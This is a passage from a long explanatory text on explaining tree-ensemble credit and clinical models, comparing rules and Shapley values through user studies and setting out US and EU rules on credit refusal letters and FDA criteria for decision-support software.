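The tests measure different things. Retraining tests whether a feature holds information that the others lack, which is a fact about the data, not the original model. The noise test's result depends on how close a case is to a cut-off. If the noise in the debt ratio has a standard deviation of one percentage point, an applicant at 41% falls to 40% or below about 16% of the time, while an applicant at 60% almost never does, even though the loan tree treats them identically. So these results don't refute Shapley values, but they undermine any general claim that one ranking is the most faithful.

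### What would settle the dispute

Methods tend to do best on the measure closest to their own aim, so a fair test would need to start from a particular use, such as explaining refusals. Researchers could take an ensemble that a lender uses and, for each refused applicant, change the features that the explanation leaves out. The explanation fails if the decision changes while the stated reasons still hold. Sufficient reasons would pass by construction. For the other methods, the failure rate would be more informative than a rank or a count of shared variables.

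The researchers would then refit the ensemble on a separate sample of applicants and check whether people who are still refused get the same reasons. Sufficient reasons could do badly on this test, because a small change in the model could change which of a decision's many sufficient reasons the program finds first.

The test should also include a small tree or rule list fitted directly to the same samples. If it predicted defaults as well as the ensemble and its reasons recurred as often, the lender would gain little by keeping the ensemble. If it did much worse on either measure, users of ensembles would have a good answer to Rudin.

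## Whether people understand and use rules better than scores

An explanation can match the ensemble and hold up on new data but still fail because people can't use it. A loan officer reviewing applicant A's refusal could get a bar chart that attributes 15 points of risk to debt and 21 to the missed payment, or a rule such as "if the debt ratio is above 40%, then refuse". Many designers of rule methods assume that people find rules easy to use, and short rules easiest. Researchers have tested this by measuring how well people understand a model, how fast they answer questions about it, how convincing they find it, and whether they follow its advice only when the advice is right. An explanation that does well on one of these measures often does badly on another.

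### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four ways of presenting a model to inexperienced users: decision tables, trees, ordinary rules and oblique rules, whose conditions combine several features in one formula. Users answered most accurately, quickly and confidently with tables. A decision table lists each combination of conditions with its outcome, like the table of the four groups of loan applicants, so the reader only has to find the right row. But ten yes-or-no conditions can produce 1,024 rows, so this advantage may not extend to larger models.

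Larger models also led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, although the relationship was weaker in parts of the experiment. Total size may be the wrong measure for trees, because a reader follows only one path at a time. Piltaver and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible*, surveyed 69 people with 98 questions and found that leaf depth and the amount of branching were better measures of difficulty.

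### What slows readers down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, separated several kinds of complexity. They wrote sets of rules about the food preferences or medical treatments of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact would affect whether it was right. The table shows how much each addition slowed their correct answers:

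| Addition | Food rules | Medical rules |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. For example, a lender could define "overstretched" as having high debt and a low income, then use that word in later rules. Each new concept slowed people down about as much as five or six extra lines. People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the conditions were written out in full each time, even though naming the concepts made the rules look simpler. The effect of repeating conditions was not statistically significant, so designers may gain little by avoiding repetition.

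None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. However, Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they analyzed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. In pilot studies, time pressure made answers much less accurate. A busy doctor might therefore make mistakes where these participants just took longer.

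The type of question did affect accuracy. Deciding whether a change would matter took people 9 to 21 seconds longer than predicting a recommendation, and their odds of answering correctly were 31% to 82% lower. Applicant A would ask this kind of question, such as "would I get the loan if I paid off my debt?" People may struggle to answer it from a set of rules even when the rules contain the answer.

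### When longer rules seem more plausible

People don't always find the shortest rule the most convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) showed online workers 158 pairs of rules and asked which rule in each pair was more plausible. The paired rules usually had similar coverage and precision but different lengths. For instance, one algorithm identified 2,160 poisonous mushrooms by their foul odor alone, while a variant of it identified 2,192 with a five-condition rule that included a white veil and closely spaced gills.

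Participants tended to find longer rules more plausible when the rules were about mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37) or the quality of life in cities (0.20). Length made no significant difference for rules about traffic accidents or films.

People may prefer longer rules because they misread "and". In everyday English, a party for "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other, so a longer list can seem to cover more cases. In a rule, each added condition can only reduce the number of cases covered. When the researchers added questions about this to the entry quiz, the share of workers who failed rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened to 0.28 for mushrooms. The questions probably also screened out careless workers, so misreading may not explain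 the whole change.

Participants also paid little attention to how much evidence supported a rule. When Fürnkranz and colleagues displayed each rule's precision and the number of films it covered, people favored rules with higher precision (a correlation of 0.24) but ignored the number of films (−0.08). In one pair, the first rule was correct for 52% of the 995 films it covered, and the second for 53% of 55 films. The second figure is far less certain, but readers may not notice. Showing coverage next to a rule is therefore a weak safeguard, and it is safer to reject rules that cover few cases before anyone sees them, as gbt-HIPS tries to do.

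Prior knowledge also matters. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand when they knew the subject (employment contracts) and harder when they didn't (contact lenses). In another early study, medical experts rejected a tree's rules as too short. They preferred a display, similar to a modern attribution chart, that gave every feature a weight and separated evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it.

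### A fraud team that trusted everything

*Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (Collaris, Vink and van Wijk, 2018) tested explanations at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. Achmea had trained a model on about 40,000 sick-leave policies, only 129 labeled as fraud. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and contained 1.3 million decisions. It gave investigators a score for each policy but no reasons.

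The researchers built two dashboards. The first ranked the features by their contributions, using the same path-following calculation as Saabas's method, and plotted how the score would change if one feature varied. The second displayed a few rules. To get them, the researchers took the paths that a policy followed through the trees, removed conditions that made little difference for similar artificial cases, and ranked the remaining rules by importance.

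Five fraud experts were very positive about the dashboards and preferred the rules, which they found clear and concise. They found the single-feature plots less useful, and most of these were nearly flat because no single feature changed the score much by itself. The model relied on combinations of features, which rules can show.

But the three techniques explained the same model in conflicting ways. The features with the largest contributions were not the ones whose plots varied most, and the most important rules used yet another set of features. Neither the fraud experts nor the company's data scientists questioned this, even when Collaris and colleagues prompted them to. The experts also mistook the explanations for causes of fraud. Some rules were plainly odd. One condition for fraud was a sickness lasting less than 50 years, because the data used numbers such as 9999 for missing values.

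The paper says the dashboards dramatically sped up the work, but it gives no timings and doesn't report whether the team caught more fraud. Its most useful finding is that expert approval is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

### Clinicians who prefer scores

Researchers seldom ask clinicians to test the explanations designed for them. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 studies on heart conditions. Almost half of those studies did not evaluate their explanations, and only 11% used feedback from health professionals. In the recent studies that did ask clinicians, attribution scores did better than rules.

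Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 heart-care professionals about a random forest that predicts whether a patient's heart failure will soon worsen. Each saw three explanations of one prediction: a SHAP chart (a bar chart of Shapley values), a table of changes that would alter the prediction, and a rule from Anchors. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten ranked the rule last. Ten found the rule incomplete, and ten complained that it added little to what they already knew, although 11 saw some use for it. The chart was not self-explanatory either, and one cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is.

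Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, surveyed 39 nurses and physicians about a neural network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care. Participants saw the same three types of explanation for five synthetic patients and rated their agreement with statements such as whether the explanation increased their trust. The scale ran from −2 to +2:

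| Statement | Attribution | Changes that alter the prediction | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The differences are small, and they were no longer statistically significant when participants rated each type of explanation as a whole at the end. Attribution also had the largest effect on which features participants considered important. But that test may have favored attribution, because participants had to rank features, which attribution charts already do, and the charts showed five to seven features while the rules averaged 3.8 conditions. About 84% of participants wanted rules limited to the few most important conditions, and nearly half wanted to see more than one type of explanation together.

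A smaller study had a similar result. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to compare SHAP with two other methods for explaining predictions of which COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. SHAP was the favorite.

People may have been choosing the richer display in each of these studies, so the results don't show that clinicians dislike rules as such. Both 2026 studies used Anchors, which probes a model from outside, and presented its rule as a line of text next to more graphic or detailed alternatives. On the insurer's dashboard, where people preferred the rules, several rules appeared in a diagram, with more information available at a click.

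### Following advice without understanding it

Ratings like these also don't reliably show what people have understood. In a Dutch experiment, 45 people without diabetes imagined choosing an insulin dose with a computer's help. One group got rules, such as a lower dose for anyone planning to drink more than one unit of alcohol. Another got examples of past situations, and a third got no explanation. The rules helped people identify the factor behind each piece of advice, and people who saw them felt they understood the system better than those without an explanation did. But the people who saw rules were no better than those without an explanation at predicting the system's advice in new situations, and how well people thought they understood it was unrelated to how well they did.

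A second experiment, with 45 other people, used a system that was wrong a third of the time. Both rules and examples made people follow the system's advice more often, including when it was wrong, and neither significantly increased the number of correct decisions. Each group had about 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Even a clear rise in correct decisions would have been hard to interpret. Let a be the share of correct advice that people follow and b the share of wrong advice that they follow. With two possible doses and a system that is right two-thirds of the time, the share of correct decisions is

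(2/3)a + (1/3)(1 − b)

Someone who follows 70% of all advice, right or wrong, makes 57% of decisions correctly. If an explanation leads this person to follow 85% of all advice, the figure rises to 62%, although the person is no better at spotting mistakes. An explanation supports good judgment only if it widens the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

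Experiments with clinicians raise the same concern. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short case histories. A model's recommendations, with various forms of explanation, did not significantly improve their choices. Brown and colleagues cite this experiment among the evidence that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the model is wrong. Haas and colleagues describe a study in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate overall but less likely to overrule the model's mistakes.

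Lage and colleagues cite a study of clinical decision support in which overly detailed explanations increased both trust and over-reliance, while short explanations or none prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. A lender or hospital that chooses the type of explanation its staff trust most could therefore end up with the type that makes them least likely to question the model.

### Rule length and the missing experiment

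Rule length predicts how fast people can use a set of rules, but the number of new concepts matters more. Length is not consistently linked to how accurately people use the rules. Larger models led to more mistakes in the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, but longer rules did not in the one by Lage and colleagues. Length is a worse guide to how plausible people find a rule, since they sometimes prefer the longer one, and there is little evidence on whether it affects how well people catch a model's errors. Counting conditions is a reasonable way to keep explanations readable, but researchers shouldn't report the count as a measure of understanding.

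None of these experiments tested loan officers, and none compared rules with Shapley values from the same tree ensemble by counting how often professionals caught the ensemble's mistakes. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) uses a loan-approval task that is a useful starting point. Participants judge an applicant from 11 features before getting any help from the model. Recording that first judgment shows when the model changes someone's mind and whether the change is for the better.

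A stronger version would randomly assign loan officers to see a Shapley chart, a short rule, a longer rule or no explanation, with equally polished displays. The model would have to be wrong about some applicants, so that the researchers could measure a and b separately. They could also ask the officers whether A would get the loan after paying off the debt, which the officers could not work out from either A's Shapley values or a rule about debt alone.

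## Whether the explanation can state the reasons for refusing credit

A loan officer can ask for a better explanation, but an applicant usually has only the refusal letter. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender that refuses an applicant to give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whatever kind of model it used. A federal rule called Regulation B sets out the details. Lenders usually give the reasons as reason codes, which are short statements such as "debt ratio".

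### What a refusal letter must contain

A lender has 30 days to notify an applicant after receiving a complete application. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, the notice must either state specific reasons or say that the applicant can request them within 60 days. A solver that takes 100 seconds to find a sufficient reason is easily fast enough to meet the 30-day deadline.

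Under Regulation B, the reasons must be specific and must include the principal ones. It isn't enough to cite internal policy or a failure to reach the lender's qualifying score, so A's letter can't just say that the model predicted a high risk of default. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on the rule. Several points in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* affect the choice of explanation:

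- The lender doesn't have to give a set number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with credit. The commentary's example is "age of automobile".
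- The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The last point weakens the legal case for explaining refusals with rules rather than scores. Rules include cut-offs, but a lender can comply with the law by listing "debt ratio" in the letter without giving a cut-off.

A lender that refuses credit must cite factors it actually scored. Surrogate models, conditional Shapley values and Rudin and Shaposhnik's summary rules can fail this requirement because their explanations can include a feature the model never uses. Interventional and path-dependent Shapley values don't have this problem.

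Lenders also need to know which part of their process led to the refusal. If an application passes the model but a loan officer then rejects it, the reasons must come from the officer's review, and the model's Shapley values are irrelevant. If the model's score falls between the ranges for approval and refusal and an officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review.

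Many tree programs can send a missing value down its own branch, and the model may learn that people who skip a question default more often. But the commentary doesn't allow a lender to give missing information as the reason for refusal if the application contains enough information for a decision. If the model counts a blank answer against an applicant, the lender could then have a true reason that it can't state. It would be safer to keep the model from using blank answers to predict default.

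A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score they used and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Those factors explain the score, not the lender's decision, so listing them doesn't satisfy the ECOA.

### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) advised lenders that they still had to give specific reasons when they refused credit based on complex algorithms. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the closest item from a sample form if it didn't reflect the real reason.

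Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, as part of a mass withdrawal of guidance going back to 2011, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The bureau's grounds were general, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The bureau held that no one should rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it reduces the burden of compliance.

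The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. The commentary still requires accurate reasons based on the factors actually scored, and it has no exception for models that are hard to explain. Lenders still may not send vague refusal letters, although they no longer have a clear statement of how the rule applies to machine learning.

In April 2026, the CFPB changed Regulation B itself. The new rule took effect on July 21 and ended the "effects test", or disparate-impact test. Under that test, a lending practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be illegal even without intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that a less harmful practice couldn't meet as well. The National Consumer Law Center opposes the change, but its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the notice requirements among the parts of the regulation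 that remain unchanged. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule.

Lenders still have the same duty to send notices, but applicants may now be able to do less with the reasons they receive. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that the notices are partly meant to protect people from discrimination. Suppose a lender using a forest refuses people who have moved recently, and this excludes far more members of one ethnic group than of others. The letter would list "length of residence" as the reason. Under the new rule, an applicant who sues has to show that the lender designed or used this factor as an intentional proxy for ethnicity, which even an accurate reason code can't show.

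The law firm Cooley points out in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still allow claims based on disparate impact. For those claims, lenders and regulators need statistics on many applicants as well as individual explanations.

### Reasons for applicants A and B

The lender in the loan example refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 40% or a missed payment in the last year. A has both problems and B has only high debt. These are the reason codes that each method would produce:

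| Method | Reasons for A | Reasons for B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, compared with all applicants | Missed payment, then debt | Debt |
| Shapley values, compared with approved applicants | Debt and missed payment, equally | Debt |
| Fragment rule | Missed payment | Debt |
| Sufficient reason | Debt or missed payment, whichever the program finds first | Debt |
| Contrastive explanation | Debt and missed payment | Debt |

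The methods agree about B only if the lender leaves out negative Shapley values. With all applicants as the baseline, B's clean payment record has a negative value larger in size than the value for debt, so a lender that ranked the values by size alone would put "payment record" first. The letter doesn't have to say how a factor counted, so B couldn't tell that the record counted in B's favor. B might then dispute a credit report that contains no mistake and do nothing about the debt.

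For A, the fragment rule and the sufficient reason each give one true reason and leave out another, so A could fix one problem and then be refused for the other. A letter based on either may also break the rule against leaving out a principal reason. Regulation B doesn't define "principal" precisely enough to settle this, but the commentary requires a lender to disclose any single factor, such as a past bankruptcy, that triggers an automatic refusal. Each of A's problems works in much the same way, so the letter should include both.

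The contrastive explanation gets A's case right, but it would fail with a lender that refuses only people who have both problems. A would then have two contrastive explanations, one for debt and one for the missed payment, and a letter based on either would leave out the other. The sufficient reason would contain both.

A better procedure would combine the methods. The lender could collect every feature that appears in at least one sufficient reason, rank these features by their Shapley values with approved applicants as the baseline, and report up to four. This procedure reports both of A's problems with either lender, and only the debt for B. Finding every sufficient reason is usually infeasible for a large ensemble, so the lender would have to use those a solver finds in the time available and might miss a feature.

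A can't tell from any of these reason codes what would be enough to get a loan. The lender could add that it approves people with a debt ratio of 40% or less and no missed payment in the last year. Regulation B doesn't require this, but it would probably help A more than any ranking.

### How the baseline changes the ranking

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval. Lenders can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

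The two averages can put different reasons first. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and requires 118 to pass. An applicant with 80 points fails:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for all applicants | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall from all | Shortfall from those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 60 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Debt | 30 | 45 | 55 | 15 | 25 |
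| Length of credit history | 10 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

The main reason for refusal is the payment record with the first baseline and debt with the second. The lender could choose either baseline, and the applicant wouldn't know which one the lender had used.

For a model that adds up separate points for each factor, these shortfalls are Shapley values in all but sign. If the model is f(x) = Σ fₖ(xₖ), the interventional Shapley value of factor k is

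φₖ = fₖ(xₖ) − average of fₖ over the baseline applicants

A tree ensemble usually has no separate points for each factor, because the effect of one feature depends on the others. Shapley values extend the same comparison to these models, which is a good argument for using them in refusal letters. But the commentary was written for scores with separate points, and it doesn't specify how similar a new method's results must be.

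The baseline also affects how A's two problems rank. Compared with all applicants, the missed payment scores 21 points and debt scores 15. Compared with approved applicants, whose default rate is 5%, each problem adds 15 points if it is counted first and 40 if it is counted second. Both average 27.5, so they tie.

Approved applicants are a better baseline for this lender than the average applicant. The average default rate for all applicants is 24%, above the lender's 15% threshold, so the lender would also refuse an applicant with average risk.

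The lender should record which baseline it chooses and keep to it. The commentary allows lenders to calculate the averages either while developing the system or while using it. If a lender updates them every month, two people with identical records could receive different reasons from the same model.

### Preventing perverse reasons with monotonic constraints

A reason can be accurate but absurd if the model has learned an accidental pattern. Suppose 18 of 100 past applicants with debt ratios from 30% to 35% defaulted, compared with 24 of 200 with ratios from 35% to 40%. A tree that separates these groups predicts default rates of 18% and 12%. If the lender refuses applicants whose predicted default rate is above 15%, it refuses someone with a debt ratio of 33% and approves someone with a ratio of 37%. The debt ratio is the true reason for the refusal, but the refused applicant could qualify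 by raising it to 37%.

A monotonic constraint prevents this. The lender specifies that predicted risk must never fall as the debt ratio rises, if everything else stays the same. When the algorithm grows a tree, it rejects any split that would give the lower-debt group a higher prediction. It also limits the predictions further down, so later splits can't reverse the order. If every tree in an ensemble obeys the constraint, so does their sum or average. In the example, the algorithm can't split at 35%, so it keeps all 300 applicants together. Their default rate is 42 out of 300, or 14%, and the lender approves them all.

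The constraint also makes interventional Shapley values safer to use. If everyone in the baseline has at least as much debt as the applicant, replacing a baseline applicant's debt with the applicant's own can't raise the predicted risk. Debt therefore can't get a positive score or appear as a reason for refusal.

Path-dependent Shapley values don't have this protection. Consider a different set of applicants, in which people with low debt are much more likely to have missed a payment:

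| Debt | Missed payment | Share of applicants | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 45% | 20% |
| Low | No | 5% | 5% |
| High | Yes | 5% | 21% |
| High | No | 45% | 6% |

In these four leaves, more debt always means slightly more risk, so the tree obeys the constraint. The lender refuses an applicant with low debt and a missed payment, whose predicted rate is 20%. Suppose the tree tests debt first. Learning first that the applicant has low debt raises the expected rate from 13% to 18.5%, because most people with low debt in this group missed a payment. Learning it after the missed payment lowers the rate from 20.5% to 20%. The path-dependent score for debt is +2.5 points, the average of +5.5 and −0.5, so the letter could cite this applicant's low debt as a reason for refusal. The interventional score is −0.5, which has the right sign. Few lenders will see a correlation this strong,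 but the example shows that a constraint on the model doesn't automatically apply to the explanation.

Monotonic constraints can also exclude real patterns. People who never use credit may be riskier than people who use a little, and a model that must treat less borrowing as safer can't represent that. Regulation B doesn't require these constraints. If an unconstrained model leads a lender to refuse someone for a strange reason, the lender has to disclose that reason, not a more sensible one.

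### Tests of explanation tools on lending models

In 2022, the nonprofit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford published one of the first large tests of explanation tools for lending. They tested open-source tools and products from seven companies on credit models of varying complexity. Some tools reliably identified the features behind a model's refusals, even when the model was complex. But no tool was best at every task, and the results depended on how people used the tools. Because the study is several years old, it is less useful for choosing a tool than for showing that lenders need to test the ones they use.

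In a newer method, Harvey, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Model-Aware Counterfactual Explanations for Random Forest*, look for a similar person who would get the loan, using the forest to measure similarity. For each tree that didn't train on the applicant, they find the leaf the applicant reaches and calculate the comparison person's share of the training cases in that leaf. They average the shares across these trees, so 20% in one tree and zero in another gives 10%. They repeat the calculation with the two people swapped, average the two results and divide 1 by that average to get a distance. An average of 10% gives a distance of 10, and people who share leaves more often are closer.

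The method then draws a straight line from the applicant's values to the other person's and counts how many of the forest's splits the line crosses for each feature. A feature with more crossings matters more to the forest's prediction. If the nearest approved person is too different for a useful comparison, the method can instead move through a series of real cases, each with a better prediction than the last.

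Harvey and colleagues tested this on the German credit data, which has 1,000 people and 61 features after they converted categories into yes-or-no columns. One applicant had a 49% predicted chance of being a good risk, just short of being classified as one. The nearest person classified as a good risk had a 58% chance. Only 12 of the 61 features had any crossings. Age had the second most, and changing the applicant's age from 34 to 42 raised the chance to 52% and reversed the decision.

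Yet the Shapley value for the applicant's age was positive, so age counted in the applicant's favor. Both results can be true because being 34 is better than the baseline used for the Shapley values, and being 42 is better still. A lender that took its reasons for refusal from the Shapley values would leave out age, even though changing only the age could reverse the refusal.

This example would also raise a legal concern for a US lender. The ECOA prohibits discrimination by age, though it permits some credit scoring systems to consider age. Although the applicant could only wait eight years, the explanation gives the lender a reason to check whether the law allows the model to use age in this way.

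In a larger test, Harvey and colleagues replaced the most important features of 500 people with those of the similar person. However many features they replaced, their ranking reversed more decisions than a ranking by Shapley values. But their ranking took the similar person into account and the Shapley values did not. A fairer test would use that person as the baseline for the Shapley values. The forest was also only 74% accurate on data in which 70% of people are good risks, so the test gives little evidence of how the method would work on a strong lending model.

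### What bank supervisors expect

Refusal letters protect applicants, while model-risk guidance is mainly meant to protect banks from their own models. US banks followed a 2011 document known as SR 11-7 until three agencies replaced it in April 2026. The new guidance appears in both the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

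The guidance covers statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. It doesn't name tree ensembles, but a forest or boosted model that estimates default rates fits the definition. The guidance excludes generative AI, because it is new and changing quickly, and fixed rules that have no statistical basis. A bank probably couldn't avoid the guidance by turning its ensemble into ten rules, since an algorithm would have derived those rules from data.

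The guidance covers explainability only briefly. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, as a practical way to check whether a model's design is sound when its theory is hard to evaluate. It sets no standard for how closely an explanation must match the model or how stable it must be. It also suggests benchmarking against other models as another option. A bank could therefore compare its ensemble with a small tree, as Rudin recommends, though the guidance doesn't require this.

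The guidance treats complexity as a source of risk, which gives banks some reason to prefer the simpler of two equally accurate models. It also calls for "effective challenge", critical review by experts who are independent enough to object and senior enough to get changes made. These experts could ask whether the reason codes match the model's decisions. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor, even though the bank may not get the code or the training data.

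Under the guidance, supervisors will not criticize a bank for non-compliance, though they may still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But false reason codes violate Regulation B, which requires accurate reasons from small lenders too.

The OCC's bulletin also rescinded a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, including its appendix on compliance. It announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comments on model risk and on banks' use of AI.

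In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of AI, which it calls "super intelligence". Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. Banks can classify a use of AI by its possible consequences, how much the bank delegates to it and how closely people oversee it, rather than by how technically sophisticated it is. By that standard, a small decision tree that refuses mortgages could deserve more scrutiny than a large ensemble that sorts customer emails.

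Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticized the framework later that month. The group said the framework fails to address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). It also wanted the framework to make boards and senior managers ultimately responsible for AI risks. In a separate report, the group called for an explanation of every unfavorable credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models.

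The audits would probably change more than the guaranteed explanations would. Applicants already have a right to specific reasons, but they can't check whether those reasons match the model. An auditor with access to the model could test a sample of refusal letters and look for any that cite a factor that counted in the applicant's favor.

*Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, thinks banks should decide for themselves how best to use new technology. In November, *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported a warning linked to Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, that rent and employment records used in lending can act as proxies for unfair practices. Reason codes can help by revealing which records the model uses, but they can't show whether "rental history" stands in for something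 else. Finding that out requires comparing the effects on different groups.

### Explanations under European law

European law gives applicants a right to more information about automated decisions than a list of principal reasons. The leading case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had automatically assessed the customer as too great a credit risk. The customer asked how it had reached that result.

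The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in February 2025. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people can request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that this means a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to get a result from the person's data. A complex formula or algorithm is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. A complete and accurate printout of A's 500 paths would therefore not meet this standard.

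The court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a contrastive explanation. The lender could tell A that the predicted default rate would fall from 60% to 20% with only one of the two problems and to 5% with neither, and that it approves people below 15%. A's Shapley values would not show this, though a ranking might still help describe the model's principles.

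A company can't withhold information just by claiming that its model is a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the company's interests against the applicant's. This weakens Rudin's complaint about secret models, though the applicant may still not see everything that the authority sees.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The person or company using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. In a case like the Austrian one, the data protection rules may already provide much of the same right.

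When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, it set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of the rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for systems such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest, so lenders would need to check for later amendments before relying on the original timetable. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment doesn't depend on that timetable, because it interprets data protection rules that have applied since 2018.

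## Whether a clinician can check the explanation

Unlike a lender's refusal letter, which explains a decision already made, a medical model's prediction goes to a doctor or nurse who still has to decide what to do. Under US law, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device therefore depends partly on whether that person can check the basis for the recommendation.

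### The FDA's four criteria

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. The current version dates from January 29, 2026, and replaced one from January 6. Software is exempt if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
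2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them.

Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but under FDA oversight. The guidance isn't binding, so developers can meet the fourth criterion in ways other than those it recommends.

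Those recommendations cover more than explaining one prediction. Developers should identify the inputs, describe in plain language how the algorithm works and how they tested it, and describe the data well enough for doctors to judge whether it represents their own patients. For each patient, the software should also point out missing or unexpected values. Models can qualify even if they are complex or proprietary.

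One of the FDA's examples comes close to meeting the fourth criterion. The software reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and tells users what it is for. It fails because the developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, gives no details on whether the training and validation data were independent, and doesn't show which variables most influenced the recommendation. A rule or a Shapley plot could show the most influential variables and perhaps some of the missing information about inputs, but not whether the data were independent.

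Software that supports urgent decisions counts as a device, however well it explains its recommendations. A sepsis alarm is a device even if a doctor could read its rule in ten seconds, because the FDA thinks people under time pressure are unlikely to review the basis for a recommendation properly and more likely to over-rely on the software. Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the new version of the guidance moved this consideration from the third criterion to the fourth.

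Tree ensembles usually produce one risk estimate, whereas the third criterion favors a list of options. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software with a single output if only one output is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Its examples show how much depends on timing:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements | FDA oversight continues |
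|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | The same prediction for the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death within 90 days or one year of a lung transplant | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements |

The same kind of forest, with the same kind of explanation, could fall on either side of this line.

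### What a path, a rule set and a Shapley plot supply

Each type of explanation gives a clinician only some of what the FDA recommends:

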